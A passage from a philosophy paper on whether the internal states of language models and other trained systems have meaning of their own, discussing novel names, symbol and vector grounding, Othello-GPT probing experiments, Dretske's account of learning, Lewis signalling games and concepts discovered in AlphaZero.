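Krzanowski (2025) is more sceptical in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, and says that the apparent meaning of a model's output depends on what people project onto it. Krzanowski uses a thought experiment about copying hieroglyphs to argue that even a conscious being with goals might produce symbols without meaning anything by them. That seems right about someone who copies an inscription she can't read. But if readers only project a meaning onto Marion Starlight, it is hard to see why "Napoleon" would be a wrong guess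 rather than just an unusual one.

### Two revolutionaries

Every candidate that gives "Marion Starlight" a bearer in GPT-4's text can make that bearer Robespierre, so the text doesn't help us choose between them. If we change the text slightly, their answers differ. Suppose the model writes only that Marion Starlight sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died on the guillotine in July 1794 at the age of twenty-six. Robespierre died at thirty-six, but Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and died on the same day, was twenty-six. Suppose also that researchers trace GPT-4's workings with the kind of method that Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and find that GPT-4's internal states for Robespierre led to the whole sentence and that the model got his age wrong.

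| Who fixes the reference | Whom the name refers to | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|
| Writers of the training text | Nobody | Neither true nor false |
| Raters | Nobody in particular | Neither true nor false |
| Designers who want names to work like descriptions | Saint-Just | Yes |
| The company, as the one responsible | No answer without help from another candidate | Unsettled |
| A user who means whoever the text best describes | Saint-Just | Yes |
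| A user who means whomever the model picked | Robespierre | No |
| Readers, on Cappelen and Dever's theory | Probably Robespierre | No |
| The model | Robespierre | No |

The entry for readers may be surprising, since the sentence is completely true of Saint-Just. But it would be true of him only because the model made a mistake about someone else, and a belief that is true by luck isn't usually knowledge. The facts about the committee and the guillotine came from what the model had stored about Robespierre, so a reader who takes the name to refer to Robespierre can learn those facts, although she will get his age wrong. A reader who sees only the sentence will probably guess that it refers to Saint-Just.

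Luke's message had the same structure, since its description fitted Gödel but its name came from Peano. "Marion Starlight" has no earlier history, but this use of it began with the model's states for Robespierre. If a user guessed Saint-Just and the model replied that the answer was Robespierre, apologising for giving the wrong age, most people would accept the correction.

This gives some reason to think the process inside the model matters, not just the text and what people want from it. It doesn't yet show that the model had an intention. Stone and Stojnić explain a slip of the tongue by the entry that led the speaker to say the word, whatever she intended. Someone could explain new names in a similar way, but would then have to say what makes a state inside the model a state about Robespierre.

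### A new term in mathematics

New mathematical terms are easier to explain, because they can be defined exactly. The best test would be a model that had introduced and named a new concept in published mathematics. The unit distance result of 2026 comes close. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs of points in a set on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid gave about as many pairs as possible. OpenAI announced that one of its models had found an infinite family of arrangements that gave more. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

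This was a new construction rather than a new named concept. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model's tools were familiar, though nobody seems to have applied them to this problem before. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Still, the mathematicians could check the proof only if it already had content that might be wrong, so their companion paper can't have given it that content. Cappelen and Dever could agree, because their theory depends on what interpreters can learn from a text, not on what they later write about it.

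Now suppose the proof had contained the line "Call a set of points frosted if each of them is one unit from at least three others." People had already given "point" and "unit" their meanings. Under those meanings, any set of points either is frosted or isn't, whatever the designers, the user or the readers think. So the new term could get its content from old words, even if nobody had thought of the concept before.

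Something must also make this line a definition rather than a false remark about frost. If a human mathematician had written it, we would normally say it was a definition because the author decided to use the word that way. In the model's proof, the word "call" and the consistent use of "frosted" in later steps might be enough to make it one. A model trained on mathematics has learned how people introduce terms as well as how they use them, so it may inherit this convention along with the old words.

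Names are harder to account for. GPT-4's answer didn't contain a line saying that "Marion Starlight" would stand for whoever had done certain things. If we supply such a line ourselves, we get the wrong result when the model makes a mistake about Robespierre's age.

### The model's own intentions

Lederman and Mahowald offer the simpler explanation that the model has intentions. If GPT-4 intended to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, Kripke's theory applies to its new name just as it applies to names people introduce, and we don't need another theory. They conclude that novel reference is some evidence that models have intentions.

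This is less extravagant than it sounds, because they have in mind interpretationism, a fairly undemanding view. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Dennett shares this view. A good explanation should make accurate predictions, apply to many situations, and be easy to use. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to doesn't help, since we have no separate way of telling when an apple wants something.

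The hypothesis works better for language models. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will probably say that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle predict this from the network's billions of values, but it is much easier to suppose that the model believes what we told it. Attributing beliefs can help even when the model makes things up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA followed simple rules, and those rules predict its replies and failures better than any beliefs would. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism doesn't require consciousness or great intelligence. Many philosophers think that fish have beliefs, even though fish aren't highly intelligent.

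Novel reference is weaker evidence that a model has intentions if we are unsure that the new names refer. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the view that they don't, and that only the old words in the model's text have inherited meanings. On that view, the user who guesses Robespierre hasn't worked out whom the name refers to, because it refers to nobody. That is hard to accept, though perhaps no harder than crediting a model with intentions. The evidence is weaker still if writers, readers and the model's internal processes can together explain the reference without the model having intentions.

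Researchers could get better evidence by rerunning the conversation many times from the point just after the model introduced the name, and asking it each time whom it had in mind. If it answered Robespierre in one run and Saint-Just in another, it probably hadn't settled on anyone. The case for an intention would be stronger if it always answered Robespierre, and if suppressing the internal states that represent him before it chose the name led it to describe someone else.

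Even then, the intention's content might be borrowed. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model may simply intend to refer to whoever "Robespierre" refers to. It would then depend on human writers much as the man in the marketplace depends on other speakers to refer to Feynman. Old Bertram is a harder case for the view that all of a model's content is borrowed, because human writers supplied the idea of a lighthouse but had never thought about this particular one.

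## Who gives content to a model's internal states?

The Robespierre example relied on states inside GPT-4 but didn't explain what would make one of them about Robespierre. Unlike the name "Robespierre", these states don't belong to any language, and no engineer assigned them meanings.

The content of a model's internal states could be derived from humans even if nobody chose it. Nobody decided what most French words would mean, but their meaning still consists in how French speakers use them. So to tell whether a state's content is its own, we have to ask what that content depends on as well as whether anyone chose it.

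### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) argues that the meaning of a computer's symbols is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He asks us to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more Chinese characters, and we would never learn what any of them meant. Someone who already spoke a language might manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, because she would know what sort of thing people write about. Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way, and that a computer with nothing but symbols is in the same position.

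His solution was to connect some of the symbols to sensory input. The system would store copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors and learn which features distinguish, for example, horses from donkeys. "Horse" would then be the name for whatever has those features. Once the system had enough such names, it could learn others from descriptions, such as "a zebra is a horse with stripes."

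### Five kinds of grounding

Language models work with vectors rather than symbols, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that a model could go round in circles among vectors just as easily. They also think that people use "grounding" for five different things. For the word "horse", these would be:

- Sensorimotor grounding connects the word with how horses look and sound, and with what it is like to ride one.
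- Relational grounding connects it with other words, such as "mare" and "animal".
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do when they make sure they are using the word for the same thing.
- Epistemic grounding connects it with stored information, such as a database of facts about horses.
- Referential grounding connects it with horses.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds connect one representation with another, and even a mental image of a horse needs something to make it about horses. They imagine millions of people who wear an implant from birth that records everything they perceive and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would associate the word "horse" with the sight of a horse and the movements of a rider. But it would have no more direct contact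 with horses than a model trained on text, since both learn from records of people's lives.

On their account, a state refers to horses if it carries information about horses, however indirectly, and if evolution or training favoured it because it carried that information. A text-only model can meet the first condition through the people who wrote the text. Similarly, most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because other people told us about it.

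The second condition is harder to meet, because the first stage of training favours whatever helps predict text, whether or not the text is true. If people often write that we use only ten percent of our brains, a model that only predicts text will do well by repeating this. But if raters then mark the claim down because it is false, training will favour states that help the model get facts about brains right. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquire the function of carrying information about the world, and that they misrepresent it when they lead to a false answer. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), keeps both conditions.

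Human rating doesn't by itself make a model's content borrowed. A breeder may keep only the dogs that find truffles, but the dogs still smell truffles, not the breeder's wishes. But raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was watching for small movements that people made when he reached the right number. A model trained on ratings might similarly develop states that track what raters will accept. Researchers could test for this in cases where the raters share a mistake. If the model's states matched the mistake, they would still be about something outside the text, but they would be about the raters' opinions rather than the subject itself, such as brains.

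Harnad (2023) replied in *Vector Grounding?* that Coelho Mollo and Millière had missed the difference between direct and indirect grounding. He agrees that most words can get their meaning through other words. He and his colleagues found that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. But a speaker has to ground those 1,000 directly, by being able to recognise and handle the things they refer to. A blind person can learn about colour from what sighted people tell her, because her own experience of other things lets her understand their words. Harnad says a text-only model has no such experience, so its words are grounded for us but not for the model.

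The two sides disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Harnad asks what words mean to the model, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what its states are about, and they don't claim that it understands anything. Some brain cells represent edges in what an animal sees, though edges don't mean anything to the cells. If grounding provides only this kind of representation, a model could have "content of its own" without having a mind, though many people would expect that phrase to imply more.

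Harnad's objection is also weaker against some newer systems. He wrote that a robot able to recognise and manipulate things "would have a shot at it". In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and records of movement. Training favours some of these models' states because those states help a robot act successfully. On this account, images alone would not be enough, and a network that only learns to match pictures with captions may refer to nothing, even if a text-only chatbot trained on ratings does refer to things.

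### Content from relations alone

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think a concept gets most of its meaning from its role among other concepts. Roughly speaking, something is a postage stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. It could be made of clear glass, or intelligent ants might use a scent instead of paper. Piantadosi and Hill deny that meaning has to start with reference, since we understand "justice" although we can't point to it, and can think about an accordion the size of an aphid although there has never been one.

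If this is right, we can find out what a model means by studying how its internal states relate to one another. Text is a good source for learning these relations, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. In an experiment that Piantadosi and Hill cite, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 some colour names with the numerical codes that screens use for them, and the model could then give codes for other colours. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that the model had already learned how colours are related, and needed only a few examples to match them with the codes.

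On this view, a model's content would depend on human writers only causally. The model's states are related as they are because of what people wrote, but the content consists in those relations, which are inside the model.

However, the same relations can fit different things. Haugeland's domino version of peg solitaire was one example. The network on Twin Earth is another, because it would have the same internal relations as ours but its state for "Peano" would be about a different man. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that reference is an optional part of meaning that matters only for some concepts. That reply works better for "justice" than for "Peano", because a thought that could equally well be about someone else isn't yet a thought about Peano.

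Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a match between a model's states and the structure of the world isn't enough to give those states content, but may do so if it plays an appropriate role. A damp patch that happens to be shaped like Portugal doesn't represent the country, but a driver's map of Portugal does, and the driver will get lost if the map is wrong. We therefore need to know whether a model's success depends on the match.

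### What a network trained on Othello keeps track of

The best evidence comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so it is hard to tell from a list of past moves which moves are legal next without working out the position.

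In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in lists of moves from Othello games. It was given neither the board nor the rules, but according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), more than 99% of its moves are legal. Li's team tested whether the network kept track of the board by using probes, simple programs that learn to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the result to hearing a bird call out legal moves in your game, then finding that it has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches your board.

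The team first tested whether probes could tell if each square was black, white or empty. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that probes able to do some calculation of their own were right 88% to 98% of the time. Linear probes, which only add up the activity using fixed weights, were right 76% to 79% of the time. Most of a board is easy to guess, though, and when *How High Is 0.6?* repeats the test, the linear probe does worse than someone could do by remembering who placed each disc and ignoring every later change of colour.

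Neel Nanda and colleagues then labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, the linear probe in the repeated test was right 98.6% of the time, compared with 74.5% for black and white. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports 99.4% over 58,000 positions from games the researchers had held back. The new labels make sense because one network predicts both players' moves, and each move depends on whose discs the next player can trap. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

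A probe shows only that the information is there, and the network might not use it. So researchers changed the network's internal activity until it represented a disc as belonging to the other player, while leaving the list of moves unchanged. Millière and Buckner report that the network then predicted moves that would have been legal on the altered board. Li's team changed several consecutive layers, which worked better than changing one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) suggests that this is because the layers build up the position gradually and use it as they go.

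Othello-GPT probably doesn't have a single method for working out the board position. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that it uses many local rules, some of which conflict, and they know of no evidence that it plays out future moves. This is a reason not to say that it understands the game as a good player does. But its rules can still be about the board, just as the half-remembered shortcuts many people use to get around their town are about streets.

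The evidence from ordinary text is less complete, because researchers can't list everything a chatbot might represent as they can list the 64 squares of an Othello board. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work in which probes predicted the coordinates of cities from language models' internal states better than chance. Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California in Claude's internal states, which provides the same kind of evidence as changing the owner of a disc in the Othello experiments.

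### Does the researcher's label supply the meaning?

Someone could accept all these results and still say that the meaning comes from people. In a comment on the 2026 blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann argues that meaning enters such a system from outside, through the people who write the text, set the training goals and interpret the outputs. On this view, the network contains only numbers, and "opponent's disc" is a label that researchers put on some of them.

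Researchers can mislabel a model's internal states, which would be impossible if their labels gave the states their meaning. The labels "mine" and "theirs" fitted Othello-GPT well after "black" and "white" had fitted the same network badly. Millière and Buckner describe a more serious failure, which Levinstein and Herrmann found when they tested probes that had learned to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, so the researchers who built them had apparently applied the label "true" to something other than truth.

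Searle could reply that a label can fit a network's state well without the content being the network's own. There is usually only one sensible way to read a calculator's display, yet its digits get their meaning from us. Altering a state and seeing the effect the label predicts doesn't completely answer this objection, because thermostats and calculators pass the same test. If you hold a lighter near a thermostat's sensor, the heating goes off, as the label "room temperature" predicts. If an engineer changes a stored 7 to an 8, the calculator's answer changes to match.

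The alterations do show that the state helps to produce the network's moves, and that the probe didn't simply compute the position itself. The network would have made the same moves, because of the same states, if nobody had ever built a probe, so the label describes something that was already happening. We can still trace the meaning of the calculator's stored 7 to someone who chose the code, but nobody chose a code for an opponent's disc in Othello-GPT.

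The layer at which researchers make the change matters. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies networks trained on conflicting versions of the rules, and reports that a change at the last layer mostly swaps one output for another. This change works well early in a game but less well later, when the network has already done more of its calculations under the old rules. Changes at earlier layers are better evidence, because the later layers then have to work with the altered position.

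Mistakes provide a further test. Suppose Othello-GPT suggests an illegal move, and a probe shows that its internal state assigns one disc to the wrong player. If correcting that state makes the next suggestion legal, we have reason to say the network went wrong because it misrepresented the board. Millière and Buckner describe a similar test for grammar, but add that it assumes some account of what the state is supposed to track. A researcher's label can't supply that account, because a state doesn't malfunction by failing to match a label applied afterwards. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training can, if it favoured the state because the state tracked the board. They are more tentative here than about ratings, since Othello-GPT's training rewarded only prediction.

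Another commenter on their post, Wojciech Kryszak, asks how this differs from the controller that keeps an oven at a set temperature. People tune both and judge whether they succeed. Coelho Mollo and Millière may have to accept that the controller also has a little content of its own. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to look for a stricter condition for having content, but that reason doesn't depend on who labels the states.

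A sceptic can also say that the states are about the text. The list of moves determines the position, so any state that tracks the board also tracks a pattern in the list. That is true, but it would be very hard to say what all the lists with that pattern have in common without mentioning the board, and Dennett's two boxes raised the same difficulty. Chatbots allow a better test, because text is often false. If a model's states track the facts about brains where most of the text repeats the myth, they aren't only about the text.

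### Translating internal activity into sentences

Some newer tools use a language model to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. These descriptions can include things nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe tests only for something a researcher chose in advance. A description that mentioned Robespierre while GPT-4 was writing about Marion Starlight would be useful evidence, especially if suppressing the activity it described led GPT-4 to write about someone else.

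The description could also be a plausible guess based on the prompt. Researchers can test for this by training the model on a fact that the prompt doesn't reveal and checking whether it appears in the description. They can also test whether another network can rebuild the original activity from the description alone. If a tool passes such tests, its descriptions probably capture information that the states carry, but this doesn't settle whether the states have content of their own. The words in the description get their meaning from English speakers, but this doesn't show that the states get their content from them too, just as a zoologist's report on a scrub jay's memories isn't the source of those memories.

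A tool that writes in English may also miss content that English has no words for. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's content might be partly "alien", because training favours distinctions that help with the model's task, and people may not draw the same ones. A tool limited to the words "black" and "white" would have described Othello-GPT badly. If a state has no human equivalent, the tool might choose the nearest English phrase, and the result would read as smoothly as a correct translation.

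### Do the states borrow from the writers?

If neither the engineers nor the researchers supply the content, the people who wrote the training text still might. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a text-only model is connected to the world only through people. They say this causal dependence explains how the model's states came to have content, but doesn't make the content any less the model's own.

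Many of a model's internal states plausibly don't borrow their content from the people who wrote its training data. Suppose a model learned about rainfall in Bergen partly from residents' diaries and partly from the printed logs of automatic rain gauges. Both sources shaped the same state, which carries information about the rain. It would be odd to say that the state borrowed some of its content from the diaries but none from the gauges, when the diarists were recording rainfall much as the gauges were.

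Names are different. If a model learned from many articles like Luke's, it might have a state that carried information mostly about Gödel's work but represented it as Peano's. The state would be about Peano only because the writers used "Peano" to refer to him, so its content would depend constitutively on them, as Luke's belief does. The same is probably true of GPT-4's state for Robespierre, which it could have acquired only from texts that named him.

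The content of Othello-GPT's state for a particular square doesn't seem to be borrowed from humans. A program generated most of the games for Li's team by choosing legal moves at random, so no writer had used those moves to say anything about that square. Opponents' discs exist only because people invented Othello, but that doesn't make the content borrowed, just as a child who notices that her bicycle has a flat tyre hasn't borrowed the thought from the bicycle's inventor.

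## Could learning without human examples produce original content?

Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves that researchers gave it. Other systems get no examples and learn only from whether their actions succeed. If such learning can produce content, a machine might have content without borrowing it from anyone. The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave the best-known account of how learning could produce content, and he thought ordinary computers had no such unborrowed content.

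### Dretske on learning

In "Machines and the Mental" (1985), Dretske compares machines with a dog that can sniff out marijuana. Beckermann explains that, on Dretske's view, the dog can detect the drug but lacks the concepts it would need to believe that marijuana is present. Dretske accepts that machines and dogs respond to meaningful signs, but he says "it isn't the meaning of the signs that figures in the explanation" of what they do. Similarly, a soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the glass would have broken whatever her words meant. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), Dretske added that computers don't truly deal with numerical information, because symbols must have some relevance for whatever manipulates them.

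His book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) describes how the meaning of a sign could come to matter. A young blue jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. Afterwards it turns away when it sees one. Even before the meal, some state of its visual system indicated the monarch's markings, in the sense that it normally occurred only when those markings were in view. The bad meal connected this state with turning away, and it did so because of what the state indicated. If the state had indicated ripe berries, it wouldn't have been active when the jay ate the butterfly, and the jay wouldn't have learned to turn away when it occurred.

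Dretske concludes that the state now has the function of indicating monarchs and has content for the jay itself. The state can also misrepresent, since the jay will turn away from a viceroy, a different butterfly with similar markings.

A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. The bend indicates the temperature, just as the jay's state indicates a monarch. If the strip switches on the heating at six o'clock, it does so because the room got cold, which Dretske calls the triggering cause. Its bending switches on the heating at all because somebody who knew how the strip behaved wired it that way, and he calls this wiring the structuring cause. What the strip indicates explains the wiring only because an engineer knew about it, whereas the jay could learn without anybody knowing anything about its visual system. So Dretske thinks the strip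 gets its job from us, while the jay's state gets its job from the jay's own learning.

By this test, the dog from 1985 seems to do better than Dretske allowed. If its trainer rewarded it only when the smell of marijuana was present, the state that indicates the smell came to control the dog's behaviour because it indicates the smell. But the state may be about only the smell, not the drug.

Instincts fare worse on Dretske's account. A moth may dive when it hears a bat without ever having learned to. Dretske thinks natural selection explains why moths with this wiring exist, but not why this particular moth's state makes it dive. His reason is much the same as Sober's for denying that selection explains an individual's traits.

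*Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains that Dretske thinks beliefs steer an agent only in combination with a desire. For example, a jay that doesn't want to eat has no reason to avoid a monarch's poison.

Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to get representation from reliable correlation and biological function fails. One difficulty is that learning reinforces whatever is useful, and a useful sign may be unreliable. A rabbit may do well to run from every rustle in the grass even if the wind causes most of them. The rabbit's state then doesn't strictly indicate a predator, although predators are the reason the state is useful. Dretske could handle this case by accepting looser correlations and still give learning the same role.

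### Does it matter who did the designing?

In "Do-It-Yourself Understanding", Dennett argued against Dretske that it can't matter whether a system designed itself through learning or something else designed it. Suppose a jay has learned to avoid monarch butterflies, and engineers copy its wiring into a robot bird that avoids them just as well. Dretske seems committed to saying that the jay's state has content for the jay, while the same state in the robot has content only for the engineers.

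Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, also questions whether learning can produce what Dretske wants, a system that tracks meanings in a principled way. He says that no such system exists, "human or otherwise", and that there are only better and worse approximations, just as there are no frictionless bearings. Natural selection can keep a good variation only if one happens to arise. Dennett thinks engineers differ from natural selection only in degree, since some are "doltish and habit-bound" and adopt whatever solution occurs to them.

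In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) discusses Cog, a humanoid robot then under construction at MIT, whose builders wanted it to learn hand-eye coordination during a long "infancy". He says the builders wouldn't be impressed by a warning that Cog would lack intrinsic intentionality, unless someone could show that it would therefore blunder about or fail to learn.

Dretske's account allows for mistakes, such as the jay's about the viceroy. He can also accept that the robot bird and the jay perform equally well. A forged banknote may buy as much as a real one, but its history makes it a forgery. Similarly, on the account in *Explaining Behavior*, what the engineers knew is part of the explanation of the robot's wiring but not of the jay's.

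This answer is less convincing when engineers copy a trained network. They can save its values and load them onto a thousand machines, none of which has learned anything. It would be strange if the original had content of its own and the copies did not. Dretske could say that the copies' states work as they do because of what the original's states indicated while it was learning, and that the engineers needn't know what any of those states indicated. But the moth's wiring is also a copy of wiring that worked for its ancestors, so he would probably have to accept the same argument for the moth.

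That would be a sensible concession. Learning and natural selection both keep what works without any thought about why it works. By contrast, even a dim engineer who wires a thermostat knows that the heating is supposed to keep people warm. Dennett therefore seems right to group learning with evolution, but the engineer doesn't belong with them if we want to know whether content is borrowed.

### A code that nobody chose

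The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in 1969 to study how people could create a common language. In the simplest version, food is behind either a north door or a south door, with equal probability. A sender sees where it is and flashes signal A or signal B. A receiver sees the signal but not the food, and tries a door. Both win if the receiver finds the food. Neither signal means anything at first.

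In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) study players who learn by a simple rule. The sender has an urn for each door, which starts with one A ball and one B ball. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one north ball and one south ball. On every turn, the sender draws from the urn for the door it sees, and the receiver draws from the urn for the signal it sees. They then put the balls back. If they won, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it used. If they lost, they add nothing.

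Here is one way the first four rounds could go. The urns are shown after each round, with N for north and S for south.

| Round | What happens | Sender's north urn | Sender's south urn | Receiver's A urn | Receiver's B urn | Chance of winning next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | 1 N, 1 S | 1 N, 1 S | 50% |
| 1 | Food south, signal A, tries south: win | 1 A, 1 B | 2 A, 1 B | 1 N, 2 S | 1 N, 1 S | 51% |
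| 2 | Food north, signal A, tries south: loss | 1 A, 1 B | 2 A, 1 B | 1 N, 2 S | 1 N, 1 S | 51% |
| 3 | Food north, signal B, tries north: win | 1 A, 2 B | 2 A, 1 B | 1 N, 2 S | 2 N, 1 S | 56% |
| 4 | Food south, signal A, tries south: win | 1 A, 2 B | 3 A, 1 B | 1 N, 3 S | 2 N, 1 S | 59% |

The last figure is the average of two cases. If the food is in the south, the players can win with signal A (probability 3/4 × 3/4) or signal B (probability 1/4 × 1/3), for a total of about 65%. If the food is in the north, the same calculation gives 1/3 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 2/3, or about 53%. The average is 59%.

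Argiento and colleagues prove that if the players continue forever, the proportion of rounds they win approaches 100% with probability 1. The players settle on one of two codes. The first pairs A with south and B with north, and the second reverses the pairing. From the equal start, each code has a probability of 1/2. After the four rounds in the table, the first code is more likely, but chance could still lead the players to the second.

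The proof has to show that the players don't get stuck with signals that carry no information. A simple measure is the number of A balls in the sender's north urn times the number of B balls in its south urn, minus the product of its other two numbers. At the start this is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, and the signals are uninformative. After round 4 it is 1 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −5. Argiento and colleagues use each kind of ball's share of the total instead of the number, and they show that the result tends to rise once it is above zero and fall once it is below. So an accidental association between a signal and a door tends to get stronger.

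In larger games, players may settle on an imperfect code, even though their expected reward rises on average, as Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) prove in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*. With three doors and three signals, for example, they might use A for both north and south, and either B or C for east. The receiver then has to guess when it sees A, and the players win only two-thirds of the time. At most, A means that the food is in the north or the south. Hu and colleagues remark that most common languages have flaws of this kind.

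If signal A comes to mean south in the two-door game, it doesn't seem to borrow that meaning from anyone. The mathematicians wrote the rules, but they didn't choose the code. If they had all hoped that A would mean north, it would still have meant south. The receiver is part of what gives the signal its meaning, because a signal it ignored wouldn't inform it of anything. But the receiver's urns weren't about anything at the start, so the signal couldn't have borrowed its meaning from the receiver.

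We can still doubt that the signal has content at all. In a computer simulation, the "food" is just a number, and a sceptic could say that the signal is about food only because a researcher calls it that. Two robots with real doors and a real battery charger would avoid this objection. It is also unclear whether A means "the food is in the south" or "go south", since the urns would be the same either way. The game also seems to pass Dretske's test for content very easily, because the signal controls what the receiver does as a result of being paired with one door when the players were winning. But two children could play the same game with bags of marbles, and few people would say that the bags were thinking about food. Anyone who denies that the marbles have content of their own must require something besides learning, such as the desires in Dretske's account of behaviour.

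### What AlphaZero learned about chess

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules but no human games. For any position, its network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. A search program uses these to explore how the game might continue and to choose moves for both sides. When the game ends, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

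(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and v is the network's estimate of it. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. An estimate of −0.5 would have given only 0.25, so the adjustment lowers the estimate for positions like this one. The second term brings the network's move probabilities, p, closer to the probabilities from the search, π. The last term keeps the network's adjustable values, θ, from growing too large.

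The network started with random values. After four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program that relied on features people had designed. In a match of 100 games, the fully trained version won 28 and drew the rest. During training it also came to play each of the twelve openings most common in human games.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although it was trained without human games or any reward for playing like a person. So a shared concept isn't enough to show that a machine borrowed it from people, since each may have arrived at it independently.

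AlphaZero's knowledge is also narrow. The same training method worked for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but produced a separate network for each. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't. They compared AlphaZero's preferred continuation in a position with worse ones its search had considered. They then looked for a vector in AlphaZero's internal activity that was consistently stronger in the better continuation.

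Schut and colleagues tested whether each vector they found was useful by trying to teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions where the concept applied. This eliminated 97.6% of the vectors. They also removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't account for those vectors consistently better than human games did.

They then tested the remaining concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them without any explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

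| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four new ones afterwards.

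Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Four players is a small sample, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general instead of learning the particular concepts. The researchers had checked for a similar effect in earlier versions of AlphaZero by teaching some of them with randomly chosen positions, but they had no comparison group of grandmasters.

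If the grandmasters learned these concepts, they got them from the machine, and it is hard to see how the machine could have borrowed them from people. But this doesn't prove that the vectors had content, since people also learn about past droughts from tree rings, which aren't about anything. Better evidence that they had content is that they belong to a network whose training favoured states that helped it judge positions. Even so, nobody can say exactly what some of the vectors represent. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common, and suggest that a truly new concept might need a new word.

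### Language models that learn from checked answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model it trained on tasks whose answers could be checked. At this stage of training, DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for following a required layout, but didn't give it any worked solutions. The model's reasoning grew longer during training, and it sometimes mixed languages in the same answer.

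R1-Zero is a less clear case of original content than AlphaZero, because it began as a network that had already learned from an enormous amount of text. It could use "seven" as a number word before it received its first reward. It probably needed this earlier training, because a network that wrote random characters would almost never solve an equation and so would almost never be rewarded. Random choices succeed more often in the signalling game, where they win half the time, and in chess, where they sometimes lead to checkmate.

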